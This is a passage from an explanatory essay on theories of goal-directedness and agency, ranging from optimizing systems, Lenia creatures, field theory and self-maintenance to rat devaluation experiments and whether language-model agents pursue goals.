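These two conditions don't settle the hardest case for Nagel's definition, the Sun, because it is far from equilibrium and recovers from disturbances. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, which Heylighen co-wrote, adds that the system must choose its direction, or appear to, unlike a leaf that goes wherever the wind blows. Allowing the mere appearance of choice weakens this condition, because appearances depend partly on the observer. *A Matter of Time* describes the limit of the attractor account differently, arguing that a system can return to an attractor that keeps it viable without having any organisation of its own for anticipating what comes next.

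### Seven bits

Convergence can be measured in bits, with one bit for each halving of the number of possible states. Suppose that a system is equally likely to start in any of 1,024 states and always finishes in one of 8. The number of possible states has shrunk by a factor of 128, and log₂ 128 = 7, so the system has narrowed the possibilities by 7 bits.

Doubling the basin to 2,048 states or halving the target set to 4 states raises the figure to 8 bits. If the target set contains all 1,024 states, as with the bottle cap, the figure is zero. The figure depends only on the ratio of the basin's size to the target set's size, so a system that narrows 1,048,576 states to 8,192 also scores 7 bits.

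The figure does not measure how large a disturbance the system can withstand. For example, a marble on a square tray of 32 by 32 cells rolls down a slope to a block of 8 cells in the middle. Once it has settled there, a push of 14 cells along any row or column leaves it on the tray, and it rolls back. A second marble rolls down to 8 cells in the middle of a sloping trough that is 512 cells long and 2 cells wide, with a sheer drop on either side. A sideways push of 2 cells always sends this marble over the edge. Both systems narrow 1,024 states to 8, so both score 7 bits.

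Two accounts of optimization differ on this point. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky measures optimization by how unlikely it was that chance alone would produce an outcome the agent ranks so highly. Flint looks mainly at whether the system keeps heading for its target when disturbed. By Flint's standard, the tray is clearly the stronger system.

### Creatures in Lenia

In most real systems, nobody can map the whole basin. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* instead probes the basins of the moving patterns in Lenia, which runs on a grid that wraps around at its edges. Each cell has a brightness between 0 and 1. At every step, a fixed growth rule brightens or dims each cell based on a weighted average of the cells around it. Under some rules, a bright patch holds together and glides across the grid. The study treats each such patch, or creature, as an attractor consisting of its normal form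 at every position and heading.

The experimenters blanked out parts of the grid so that nearby cells computed their averages only from the cells that remained visible. They tested four creatures in ten layouts of these blind regions, starting each creature at the centre in each of 360 directions. Each of the 14,400 runs lasted 2,000 steps. Three of the four creatures tended to turn away from the blind regions, although nobody had designed them to. The Orbium survived longest on average, and when it approached a region at an angle, it usually veered off before its body got there. Another creature often travelled along the edges of blind regions, and a third sometimes collapsed into a pulsing shape and came out heading the opposite way. The fourth died when it met a blind region.

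To find out why, the experimenters put a blind patch of 3 by 3 cells at each point of each creature's body. They counted a creature as recovered when its form returned to the range of variation recorded in undisturbed creatures. A patch on the right flank turned the creature left, and a patch on the left flank turned it right. Large turns happened only when the creature became badly distorted and recovered slowly. The spots where a patch caused large turns were next to spots where a patch was fatal. The experimenters concluded that creatures change direction when a disturbance takes them close to the edge of their basin.

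It calls this partial equifinality, because a creature's form returns to normal but its heading doesn't have to. This freedom is useful because a creature that also recovered its old heading would go straight back toward the blind region.

The results count against measuring goal-directedness by the size of the basin alone. None of the small patches killed the creature that followed the edges, although some made it change form or grow out of control. The Orbium had fatal spots at its front but still survived longest in the ten environments. The layout of its weak points helped it, because the spots that turned it came before the fatal ones in its direction of travel. These results compare only four creatures, each with its own rules, under one kind of disturbance, so the pattern may not hold in general.

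The study leaves open whether the geometry of a basin could provide a general measure of goal-directedness. It offers no way yet to predict from a creature's rules whether it will avoid blind regions. It also notes that nothing guarantees a turn away from the danger. A creature that turned toward blind regions could have an equally large basin and be just as free to change heading, so a geometric measure would have to account for how the creature's turns relate to its surroundings.

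### Black holes, speed and small targets

Ramana Kumar's counterexample to Flint's definition is a galaxy with a large black hole at its center. If the galaxy's matter ends up inside the black hole, the galaxy seems to be an optimizing system whose target is an even larger black hole. Flint accepts this, and says the same of a large planet that pulls smaller ones into itself. He thinks both cases resemble a ball rolling downhill, in that they are optimizing systems but don't respond to obstacles in any meaningful way, and that his definition isn't yet a good definition of agency. He could have rejected the galaxy example, and the colliding planets are a better one, because most stars orbit a central black hole without falling in, and a nudged star usually moves to a new orbit, as a satellite does.

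Another critic of Flint would define agency as optimization plus learning. On this proposal, an agent can steer many environments toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. That excludes the planets, along with pandemics and runaway global warming, which the critic thinks Flint's definition would include. It also excludes the thermostat, which works in many rooms but learns nothing about any of them.

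Goals with no final state are a more serious problem. A driver who wants to go as fast as possible has no target speed, because at any speed the driver would rather go faster. The car's speed may converge on its top speed, say 180 km/h, but this target set describes the car's limits and not the driver's goal. A more powerful engine might raise the top speed to 200 km/h without changing what the driver wants.

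Heylighen and Joslyn's definition is more flexible because it allows a goal to be a rate of increase or a gradient that ranks some states above others. A steady acceleration can be an ordinary end state if acceleration is one of the system's variables, but a goal such as going "as fast as possible" requires the ranking.

Several of Flint's critics suggested replacing the target set with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to more preferred outcomes. An optimizing system would then be one whose utility tends to rise despite disturbances. Flint objected that some utility function fits whatever a system does, so every system would count as optimizing. One critic answered with the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone moves the rock out of the box, nothing else happens, so the only function that fits gives every position the same value. Flint agreed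 that such a function amounts to no optimization. But he pointed out that a function that rises with disorder would still fit every physical system, and he had no measure of how tightly a function constrains what a system does. Measures based on predicting an agent's actions also address this problem.

Flint's definition also requires the target set to be small without specifying how small. A defender can reply that optimization comes in degrees, which bits could measure, so no cutoff is necessary. But the number of bits depends on what the observer counts. A metal bar that is hot at one end gradually reaches an even temperature. The bar seems to be a powerful optimizer if the observer counts patterns of temperature along it, because very few of them are even, but hardly an optimizer at all if the observer counts ways of distributing energy over its atoms, because nearly all of those look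 even from the outside. Billiard balls always come to rest but have no favoured arrangement, so they converge only if the observer counts their speeds as well as their positions. An observer could also add ten irrelevant switches to the 7-bit system, each of which resets to zero at the next step. This would make the basin 1,024 times larger without changing the size of the target set, so the score would rise to 17 bits.

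One suggested remedy is to use the simplest adequate description of the system, though two observers may still disagree about which description is simplest. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) gives a reason to think that every description with a small target set leaves something out. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different complete states of a closed system never lead to the same later state. In a description of the builders' sealed chamber that included every particle, 1,024 possible starting states would lead to 1,024 different final states. The builders reduce the number of possible brick arrangements, but their memories and the motion of the air retain traces of where the bricks began.

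Samengo illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that operates a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules through only from right to left. Ten molecules can be divided between the chambers in 1,024 ways, and the demon reduces these to one, a narrowing of 10 bits. But the demon's memory records where the molecules came from, so an observer who counts the demon as part of the system finds no narrowing. Samengo concludes that observers create agents by deciding where a system ends.

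That goes too far. Observers choose whether to describe the gas alone or the gas and the demon together, but their choice doesn't affect whether the gas ends up on the left from every starting arrangement. No choice of boundary will make a satellite without thrusters return to its old orbit, either.

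## Direction from outside and control from inside

A bacterium released anywhere in a food gradient tends to end up near the food. Its basin and end state are easy to describe, but they don't explain what steers it. The gradient provides the direction, and the bacterium's own machinery does the swimming. Two accounts of living things disagree about what would make the tendency the bacterium's own. According to field theory, direction comes from something larger that surrounds the moving thing, and how far the tendency is the organism's own depends on how much of the guiding happens within it. On the self-maintenance view, the tendency is the organism's own if the activity helps keep the organism in existence.

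### A small thing in a large field

Field theory keeps Nagel's persistence and plasticity and tries to explain how anything can have them. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) argue that a goal-directed thing sits inside a larger structure, a field, which is present wherever the thing goes. A homing torpedo, for example, travels through the sound of its target ship. If a current pushes it sideways, the sound is there too, so it can correct its course. It can also start from anywhere the sound reaches.

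Babcock and McShea's favourite animal example is the dung beetle. A beetle rolls its ball of dung straight away from the pile, over stones and through grass, before other beetles can steal it. It keeps to a straight line by using polarized light in the sky or, at night, the Milky Way. Their paper *Agency as Internal Control* describes an experiment in which researchers blocked beetles' view of the sky with small shields on their heads. The beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. Babcock and McShea agree that a beetle also needs its eyes, brain and legs, but argue that these can't guide it by themselves. A map or a fixed series of footfalls stored in the brain would fail as soon as the map was wrong or a stone knocked the beetle off course.

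The experiment shows that beetles need the sky, but it does not establish Babcock and McShea's claim that only the polarized light carries information about where the pile is. The sky looks the same whether the pile is north or south of the beetle. It provides a fixed direction against which the beetle can check its heading, but something else must set that heading and make the beetle leave in the first place. The bacterium is a better example for the theory because the concentration of food does indicate where the food is.

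Gravity is also a field, so a rock falling down a well is goal-directed, though only minimally. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, argues that a thing is more goal-directed the more it can depart from its path and return. He ranks a ball in a bowl slightly above the rock, because the ball can roll up the side briefly and come back, and a torpedo well above both. He thinks the rock seems purposeless mainly because people know the law that governs its fall. If someone discovered a law that predicted a bacterium's search for food almost perfectly, the bacterium would look just as mechanical, but its behaviour would not have changed.

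### Putting numbers on persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned Nagel's two marks into measurements. To find a system's persistence, they count its moves in some region (*N*) and the moves that bring it closer to the goal (*G*). If a randomly moving thing would make a share *R* of its moves toward the goal, persistence is

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*).

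This is 0 for a random wanderer and 1 for something that never moves away from its goal. To measure plasticity, they plot the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance, fit a straight line, and divide 1 by its slope. Something that always heads directly for the goal travels one extra unit for each extra unit of starting distance, so its slope and plasticity are both 1. A plasticity of 0.5 means that each extra unit of starting distance adds two units of travel.

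They first applied the formulas to *E. coli* bacteria filmed in a narrow channel, along which the concentration of a chemical attractant rose steadily. In one stretch of the channel, 13,283 of 25,808 half-second moves (51.5%) went toward the higher concentration, which gives a persistence of 0.03 when *R* is 0.5. Persistence was about 0.04 in most stretches, meaning that about 52% of moves went toward the higher concentration. Plasticity was 0.714 for reaching one line across the channel and 0.502 for reaching another line nearer the high-concentration end.

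The other subject was a person who moved one finger along the lines of a grid to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate. Over 40 searches, persistence mostly ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 and was higher within about four grid steps of the source, where the person could feel the warmth. Plasticity was only 0.176.

The person did better on persistence and the bacteria on plasticity, which Lee and McShea take as a sign that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components. They also warn that the set-ups were too different to compare the species, and this weakens their inference because the set-ups might explain the pattern. For instance, plasticity was measured only in bacteria that reached the line while the camera was following them, whereas the person searched until they found the source. Lee and McShea's thought experiment is more convincing. It compares a person who zigzags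 toward a goal, getting very slightly closer with nearly every step, with another who mostly drifts sideways but sometimes rushes straight at the goal. The first person is more persistent, but the second is more plastic.

A rock dropped in open air would score a perfect 1 on both measures, because it always moves toward the ground and its path is as long as the drop. Yet Babcock gives the rock almost no persistence or plasticity. Lee and McShea avoid directly contradicting this by offering their formulas only for systems that people already agree are goal-directed. The formulas measure how directly a system approaches its goal in the conditions of the trial, but not which disturbances it could overcome, and the rock could overcome few.

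### Two swimmers

A swimmer caught in a rip current moves steadily out to sea, however hard they swim for the shore. Another swimmer heads out to sea on purpose, to get away from noisy children. Babcock and McShea count both as goal-directed but only the second as an agent, at least with respect to leaving the shore. The noise is as external as the current, but it works through the swimmer's wants, moving only someone who hears and dislikes it, while the current would carry a log just as far. Babcock and McShea picture these wants as a large pattern of activity in the brain, with smaller centres for controlling movement nested inside it. This pattern is the field that does most of the guiding, and it is part of the swimmer.

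On this theory, agency is the special case of goal-directedness in which the guiding field and the thing it guides are both inside the system. Agency depends on control. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Babcock and McShea say that *A* controls *B* if changes in *A* reliably show up as changes in *B*. A bacterium controls its flagellum, the whip-like tail that propels it, but a rock controls no part of itself. A hurricane has a little agency because its rotating mass of air directs the eye and eye wall that form within it.

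Agency also comes in degrees, which roughly follow the number and depth of the levels inside a system. A bacterium has few levels. In a beetle, the part of the brain that receives light directs a central region, which directs smaller units within it, which direct the legs. Separate systems for getting around obstacles, following smells, growing, and repairing itself each add to the beetle's control. Humans have many more, which is why they can do something as precise as threading a needle.

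Babcock and McShea present this only as a rule of thumb, and it would fail as a strict rule. Suppose an engineer puts twenty thermostats one inside another, each setting the dial of the next, with the innermost controlling the heater. This device has far more levels than an ordinary thermostat but does nothing more. The theory also doesn't say exactly what a field is, so it is unclear which levels to count. The John Templeton Foundation's *Purpose agency and field theory*, which describes a research grant to develop the theory, acknowledges that this needs more work.

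*E. coli* swims in straight runs separated by random tumbles. In a food gradient, it makes longer runs where there is more food, so on average it moves toward the food. Without a gradient, it keeps running and tumbling but heads nowhere in particular. Babcock and McShea reach the surprising conclusion that the bacterium has *more* agency without a gradient, since nothing outside constrains it. They also conclude that a beetle gains agency when a shield hides the sky. They readily accept these results because they think organisms do best by giving up some control to their surroundings, and a bacterium that never does so will starve.

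But their definition of control doesn't support the conclusion. A gradient changes the state of the machinery inside the bacterium, and the machinery changes how the flagellum turns. The flagellum still responds to the machinery as reliably as before, so the gradient has gained some control without the bacterium losing any. The rip current is different because it overpowers the swimmer's muscles, while a food gradient doesn't push the bacterium anywhere.

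### Keeping oneself in existence

The self-maintenance view starts from the difference between a stone, which lasts if nothing disturbs it, and a cell, which falls apart if it stops working. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, define an autonomous system as a set of processes that generate and sustain an identity under precarious conditions. Each process depends on at least one other process in the set, a property they call operational closure. The conditions are precarious because any of the processes would run down without the others. In a cell, for example, the membrane holds the enzymes together and the enzymes help make material for the membrane, so neither would last long without the other.

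On this view, an end is intrinsic when the system's activity maintains the conditions the system needs to exist. Finding food matters to a bacterium because it would soon die without food, whereas reaching the ground doesn't help a rock continue to exist. The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio therefore count a bacterium climbing a food gradient as a minimal agent. Di Paolo and Iizuka regard a system's goals as its designer's if the designer fully specifies the system and it can't rebuild itself.

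The swimmer who dislikes noise seems to be a counterexample, because a few minutes of shouting wouldn't have threatened the swimmer's survival. Supporters of the view reply that an organism maintains more than its body. Di Paolo and Iizuka allow for self-sustaining patterns at several levels, including social ones. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama connect particular goals to maintaining an organised way of perceiving and acting, and so to maintaining the system's identity. The swimmer might be protecting a habit of quiet mornings. Including such patterns makes the view more plausible for people but harder to test, since almost anything a person does could help to maintain some pattern in their life.

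Barandiaran and Rama add three requirements for behaviour with a genuine goal. The system must start the action in relation to the goal, adjust it when something interferes, and end it in a way that fits the outcome, by registering success, persisting or giving up. The rock doesn't meet these requirements, because nothing in it registers that it has landed.

### Terminal and target-directed processes

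*A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* (Deacon and García-Valdecasas, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of process that lead to an end state. In a terminal process, outside conditions drive a change until it can go no further. A dropped object comes to rest on the floor, two magnets pull together until they touch, and sugar spreads through a cup of tea until it is evenly concentrated. A target-directed process does work to bring about something that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and conditions inside the system determine where it stops. Examples are lifting the object onto a shelf and pulling the magnets apart. Stirring the tea also counts because it makes the sugar dissolve faster, even though the sugar would have dissolved anyway.

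All of these examples involve a person who already has goals. Deacon and García-Valdecasas ask how a much simpler system could come to have a target of its own. Whirlpools and convection cells produce order that nobody imposed on them, but Deacon and García-Valdecasas classify them as terminal because they use up the difference in temperature or pressure that drives them. Their form also depends entirely on that difference and on the material they are made of. A bacterium uses up its food too, so consumption alone can't distinguish living systems from whirlpools. A living system must also have something that holds its processes back before they run out.

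To show how this might work, Deacon and García-Valdecasas describe a hypothetical molecular system called an autogen, which resembles a virus but needs no host. Molecules A and B each speed up the other's formation. On its own, this reaction would accelerate until the raw materials ran short or the molecules drifted apart. The reaction also produces other molecules that fit together into a closed shell. Shell-building alone would stop once it had used up the shell molecules nearby.

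Each process supplies what the other lacks. The reaction keeps producing shell molecules, so shells tend to form where it is running fastest. When a shell closes around some of A and B, it keeps them together and cuts them off from the raw materials, so the reaction stops before using those materials up. If something later breaks the shell near more raw materials, the reaction restarts and makes new shell molecules, which enclose it again. This sometimes produces two autogens instead of one.

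The sealed autogen is inert, so most of the time it does no more than a marble at the bottom of a bowl. The case for saying it has an end of its own rests on what it would do if it were damaged. The marble would also return to its end state after a push, but the autogen would rebuild the parts that return it to that state. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Origins of biological teleology*, call the model a proof of principle because they describe it in enough detail for someone to build it. Until someone does, the model shows that such an organisation is possible in principle, but not that real molecules would behave this way.

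*A Matter of Time* puts more weight on parts wearing out. A catalyst works on one timescale and the cell repairs or replaces it on another, so the cell survives only if replacement keeps pace with decay. The paper calls this regeneration of a system's own constraints autonomy, and defines goal-directedness as maintenance biased toward keeping the system viable. Agency also requires the system to adjust its interactions with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. This standard is much higher than Babcock and McShea's, and a hurricane falls far short of it. A nonliving system could still meet it if it regenerated its own constraints and had the required kind of anticipation.

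The emphasis on decay also helps with the Sun, which was a problem for definitions based on persistence or attractors. Fusion in the core stops gravity from crushing the Sun, and gravity keeps the core hot and dense enough for fusion. Each process limits the other, somewhat as the two processes in an autogen do. But fusion doesn't produce gravity, and gravity wouldn't fade if fusion stopped, so the Sun regulates itself using something it doesn't have to maintain.

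### What each side says against the other

García-Valdecasas uses the distinction between terminal and target-directed processes to criticize field theory. In *Living systems are targeted* (2025), he objects that the theory counts too many physical processes as teleological and overlooks that organisms generate their own sources of guidance. *A Matter of Time* similarly objects to calling every stable system an agent, because this would erase the difference between norms that a system produces and goals that an observer, a designer or an external field assigns to it.

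Babcock replies that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that the rock has very little of it. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the critics think that the rock and the beetle differ in kind. Field theorists also distinguish between guidance from outside and guidance from inside, but this distinction groups the hurricane with the beetle.

Babcock also argues that the self-maintenance view has trouble excluding the hurricane. Mossio and Leonardo Bich try to exclude it by separating closure from mere cycles. They class hurricanes, candle flames and the water cycle as mere cycles, which involve one level of causation, while closure involves two. Babcock complains that they give no example of the two levels, but a cell can provide one. Its chemical reactions are one level, and the enzymes that channel the reactions without being used up are the other. The cell has closure because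 its reactions also produce its enzymes. A hurricane's winds help to keep its shape, but the hurricane has no comparable set of parts for them to rebuild.

Babcock takes a further objection from the philosopher Justin Garson, that the self-maintenance view gives functions to the wrong things. Panic disorder helps keep itself going, so on this view it would seem to have a function. A defender can answer that the self-maintaining system is the patient, whom the disorder harms. That answer is harder to give once the view also covers habits and ways of life, because a pattern of panic and avoidance can become a way of life.

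Babcock and McShea object that Moreno and Mossio reduce the environment to a trigger. A trigger sets off a response and then has no further role, whereas a gradient keeps directing the bacterium for as long as it swims. This correction is fair, but supporters of the self-maintenance view can accept it, because Di Paolo and Iizuka's definition already allows a system to depend on outside conditions and does not rule out those conditions guiding the system.

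Lee and McShea's bacteria are a harder case for the self-maintenance view. The attractant in the channel was a chemical that *E. coli* can't metabolize, so moving toward it did nothing to keep the bacteria alive. A defender could say that the same machinery usually leads bacteria to food, but that reply is no stronger here than it was for the moth and the insecticide. The case is not a problem for field theory, because the bacteria were following a gradient whatever it was made of. For the same reason, field theory gives no grounds for saying that anything went wrong.

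### Two meanings of "inside"

Part of the disagreement arises because the two accounts define "inside" differently. In field theory, a field is internal if it lies within the organism's boundary and surrounds the part it guides. Babcock and McShea admit that the boundary can be hard to find, since an ant may be mainly a part of its colony, and the colony may be the agent. On the self-maintenance view, a process is inside the system if it depends on the system's other processes and helps to sustain them.

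The same thing can be inside a system in one of these senses and outside it in another. A pacemaker sits in a patient's chest and controls the heart, so it is inside by field theory's standard. But the body can't repair it or replace its battery, so it is outside the self-maintaining network. A spider's web is outside by the first standard because it lies beyond the spider's skin, but inside by the second because the spider makes it, mends it and lives on what it catches.

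The two accounts nearly agree about embryos, because they describe the same arrangement with different emphases. An embryo's cells release molecules that form gradients spanning many cells, and these gradients influence where each cell goes and what it becomes. Field theorists emphasize that this guidance comes from outside each cell. Deacon and García-Valdecasas accept that the influences on each component of an organism come from outside that component, but emphasize that the organism's other components produce them.

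They disagree again about the thermostat. Its metal strip controls the switch from inside the case, which would give the device a small degree of agency if the strip counts as a field. But the thermostat cannot keep the strip from rusting.

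## Goals as internal states that guide behaviour

On a third family of views, a system has a goal only if something inside it stands for the end state and steers what the system does. When someone sets a thermostat to 20 °C in a room at 15 °C, for example, the setting stands for a temperature the room hasn't reached yet. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield, in *Teleology* (1976), called theories of this kind internalist. Externalist theories, such as Braithwaite's, define goal-directed behaviour without mentioning the system's internal states.

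### Ends that never arrive

One of Woodfield's counterexamples to externalism is a fish that thrashes in a net and never gets out. Quilici Gonzales, Teixeira and Oliveira (1983) trace the example to Larry Wright in *WOODFIELD, A.R*, a review of Woodfield's book. The fish is plainly trying to escape, but its behaviour doesn't converge on open water. An externalist can answer that it would have escaped from a weaker net, but that answer fails for impossible ends. An inventor may spend decades trying to build a perpetual motion machine, though no physically possible change in circumstances would produce one. Building the machine is still the inventor's goal because the inventor has an idea of it.

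Some philosophers therefore separate two kinds of goal-directedness. It is implicit when behaviour converges on an end in the right way, whatever happens inside the system, and explicit when the system represents the end. One person can have both kinds at once, with different ends. A gambler who plays every evening until the money is gone converges on an empty wallet, whatever the starting sum or the games played, and a win only delays it. But the gambler wants a full wallet, and most people would call that the goal.

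Woodfield also tried to repair externalism by adding that a goal must benefit the organism, which is close to Bedau's proposal. He abandoned the repair because of a counterexample, an imaginary calf with a genetic abnormality that makes it suck the tip of the cow's tail instead of her teats. The tail is the calf's goal, though sucking it does the calf no good.

Woodfield's own theory explains goal-directed behaviour by beliefs and desires. A man who takes an antibiotic to cure his flu does so because he wants to be cured and believes the antibiotic will help. Together these produce a desire to take it, and once he believes the moment is right, that desire leads to an internal state that controls the act. Antibiotics don't work on flu, so no record of successful cures could reveal his goal, but his mistaken belief explains what he does. Woodfield lets internal states that merely resemble beliefs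 and desires play the same part, so the theory isn't limited to creatures with minds. Quilici Gonzales and colleagues accept the analysis but complain that desire and belief may be as puzzling as purposive behaviour itself.

### The comparison loop

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky offered a simpler model of an internal goal. In *7.9 INTENTIONS*, a page of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), he describes Builder, an agent that stacks blocks. If someone knocks its tower down, Builder rebuilds it just by continuing to find blocks and place them on top of others. Minsky thinks Builder wants a tower only if, besides persisting in this way, it contains "something like an image or a description of a tower".

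He calls a mechanism with both features a difference-engine. A digital thermostat shows how one works:

1. It stores the end state, say 20 °C.
2. It measures the present state, say 17 °C.
3. It subtracts one from the other and gets a difference of 3 °C.
4. It does something that reduces the difference, which here means switching on the heater, and goes back to the second step.

An older thermostat with a metal strip also registers the difference between the set temperature and the room temperature, but without arithmetic. Turning the dial moves an electrical contact, warmth bends the strip, and the strip's position relative to the contact reflects that difference.

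Minsky thought it futile to ask whether difference-engines "really" want anything. He notes that the eighteenth-century physicist Jean Le Rond d'Alembert could predict a rolling ball perfectly by treating it as a difference-engine whose goal is to reduce its own energy, and he concludes that the distinction between systems that want things and systems that don't exists only in some observer's mind. But the ball differs from the thermostat in a way that doesn't depend on observers. Turning the dial gives the thermostat a new end before anything in the room has changed, and nothing in the ball or the slope works like that. Digging a deeper hollow for the ball to roll into changes the end state itself, not a description of it.

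Woodfield raised a different objection to feedback loops. He argued that feedback explains how a system controls its behaviour to achieve a purpose, but not what it is to have one. The fish has a purpose even though many of its movements don't depend on what it senses. An internalist can accept this by requiring a stored end state but not continual correction.

Requiring a stored end state also has the awkward consequence that a thermostat has a goal and *E. coli* doesn't, the reverse of what the self-maintenance view implies. *E. coli* times its tumbles by comparing the concentration around it with the concentration a few seconds earlier, so it keeps a trace of its recent past but no description of where it is going. An internalist could count its bias toward rising concentrations as a description of what it is after. That seems too generous, because the bias is just a disposition to behave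 in a certain way, like a marble's disposition to roll downhill.

### When a setting stands for a temperature

It is unclear whether a thermostat's setting represents a temperature. Correspondence alone can't be enough, since the amount of rust on the thermostat's metal strip corresponds to the device's age, and nobody thinks the rust represents that age for the thermostat. The setting is a better candidate because the device uses it to control the heating. Turning the dial from 20 to 22 warms the room by about two degrees. The device doesn't use the numbers printed on the dial, and would work just as well if they wore off.

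A system's use of an internal state may not be enough to settle what the state stands for. Barandiaran and Rama note that a standard approach to meaning appeals to biological norms that make error possible. A goal can be unmet without being mistaken, so a cold room isn't an error in the thermostat's setting. A more useful example is the thermostat with the warped strip, which holds the room at 26 °C with its dial at 20. If the setting stands for whatever temperature the device maintains, it stands for 26 °C, and the device can hardly ever be wrong. If it stands for 20 °C, something other than how the device now works must make that so.

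A thermostat's setting steers the heater without anyone's help, but it stands for 20 °C only because the manufacturer calibrated the dial. Most theories of meaning that rely on biological norms derive those norms from evolutionary history, while Barandiaran and Rama derive them from self-maintenance. A thermostat has no evolutionary history and does not maintain itself, so it has neither source of norms. Woodfield thought that people find it natural to attribute a purpose to a thermostat partly because they project its maker's purpose onto it, and that they are wrong to do so.

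### Rats and spoiled food

Experimenters can test whether a representation of an outcome guides an animal's behaviour without knowing what that representation looks like in the brain. They need to rule out a simpler explanation, the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, in which a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and a response. On this theory, a rat that has earned food by pressing a lever presses again because the lever is there. The food strengthened the connection between the lever and pressing but isn't part of what the rat learned.

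Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that didn't depend on pressing. According to Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, the rats earned 50 rewards at one per press and another 50 at an average of one per nine presses. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the control group an aversion to the free food. Researchers usually create such an aversion by letting a rat eat the food and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which upsets its stomach. When the rats had access to the lever again, pressing it produced nothing, and in both experiments the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls.

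The law of effect predicts no difference. The rats acquired their aversion apart from lever pressing, so it couldn't have weakened the connection between the lever and the response. No food arrived during the test, so the rats couldn't learn then that pressing led to food they now disliked. General wariness can't explain the result either, because later tests showed that the controls had an equally strong aversion. The natural explanation is that the rats combined two things they had learned separately: that pressing produces this food and that this food is bad.

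A drop in responding doesn't always have that explanation. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar water, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. They then injected eight rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill, straight after the rats drank the sugar water. Another eight got the injection six hours after drinking, too late to develop an aversion to it. In a test the next day, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as much. In a further experiment, rats cut back on the first action only if they had tasted the sugar water again since being ill. Balleine and colleagues conclude that actions close to the reward depend on a simpler kind of conditioning,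 while earlier ones depend on a value that the rat has to update by tasting. This is disputed, because the psychologist Robert Rescorla found a drop without any second tasting. Even the simpler process seems to involve some representation of the reward, but not of the action as a means to it.

*Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* explains that, under Anthony Dickinson's definition, a rat's action is goal-directed only if the rat represents both what the action causes and how much the outcome is currently worth, and the two representations together make sense of the action. Nelson describes a 1998 experiment in which Dickinson and colleagues tested the causal requirement. Rats first pressed two levers for food pellets. Sugar solution then began to arrive by itself about every 30 seconds, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 rewards on each lever during training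 pressed that lever less than the other, while rats that had earned 360 kept pressing both.

Christopher Adams found the same effect of long training in devaluation experiments published in 1982. Rats pressed a lever for either 100 or 500 rewards, one for each press. Adams then gave half of each group free food in the same chambers and made them ill. In a test where pressing produced no food, the rats made ill after 100 rewards pressed significantly less than their controls, but those made ill after 500 pressed about as much as theirs. When pressing produced food again, the rats that had been made ill pressed less in both groups, which indicates that the 500-reward rats already had the aversion during the first test.

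The law of effect explains this result well. If the sight of the lever is enough to trigger pressing, a change in the food's value can't affect the pressing until the food arrives. But repetition doesn't fully explain the result. In another of Adams's experiments, some rats made no more rewarded presses than a lightly trained group but received as much food as a heavily trained one, most of it without having to press. Their pressing was also insensitive to devaluation.

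People may not form habits so readily in the laboratory. *The evaluation of devaluation* lists several failed attempts to replicate the first experiment to find that people respond more habitually after long training, and suggests that many apparent habits come from weak devaluation procedures. In three experiments in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, people given three days of extra training reduced their responding as much as people given less training when responding began to count against them. These results cast doubt on how easily habits form, but not on the finding that an outcome's value can guide behaviour. For example, in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, briefly trained mice pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned by pressing than after filling up on a different one.

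In one sense, an overtrained rat still presses the lever for food. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* argues that habits exist to bring about rewarding outcomes, so a habitual action also happens in order to bring one about. That purpose explains why the rat has the habit, but it doesn't let the rat take into account that the food has gone bad, which is the ability the internalist cares about.

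### A thermostat with a goal and a language model without one

The psychologist Michael Tomasello (2025), in *Agency and Intentionality*, describes agents as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them and monitor whether their behaviour is working. He discussed AI later that year in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Goal-Directed Agency*, he argues that a thermostat is goal-directed and that a large language model, despite its abilities, is not. The thermostat compares the room's temperature with its setting and acts on the difference, whereas the model responds to a prompt and stops, without monitoring the effects of its response.

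A language-model agent can see whether its actions worked. Suppose a user tells it to make all 40 of a program's tests pass. The agent runs the tests, sees that 3 fail, edits the code, and repeats the process until all of them pass. The instruction stays in the text that the model reads at each step, so every part of Minsky's loop seems to be present. Tomasello reportedly grants that AI systems able to perceive and act in a virtual environment might be goal-directed, so his claim applies only to a model that answers and stops. Even that model gets a little feedback, because it reads what it has already written and can correct a mistake partway through an answer.

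The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, published a more sceptical view, that developers can't "simply combine perception, planning and action modules" and expect robust goal-directed behaviour. Agents now carry out long software tasks on their own, so the combination works better than this suggests, at least where tests show whether the work is right. But this success doesn't prove that the instruction is guiding the agent. The agent might just edit the code when tests fail, as an overtrained rat presses a lever when it sees one. To find out, a user could adapt the rat experiment by mentioning in an unrelated message that the company has scrapped the program. An agent guided by the value of the outcome should stop, or at least ask, before it runs another test.

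### Labels that do nothing

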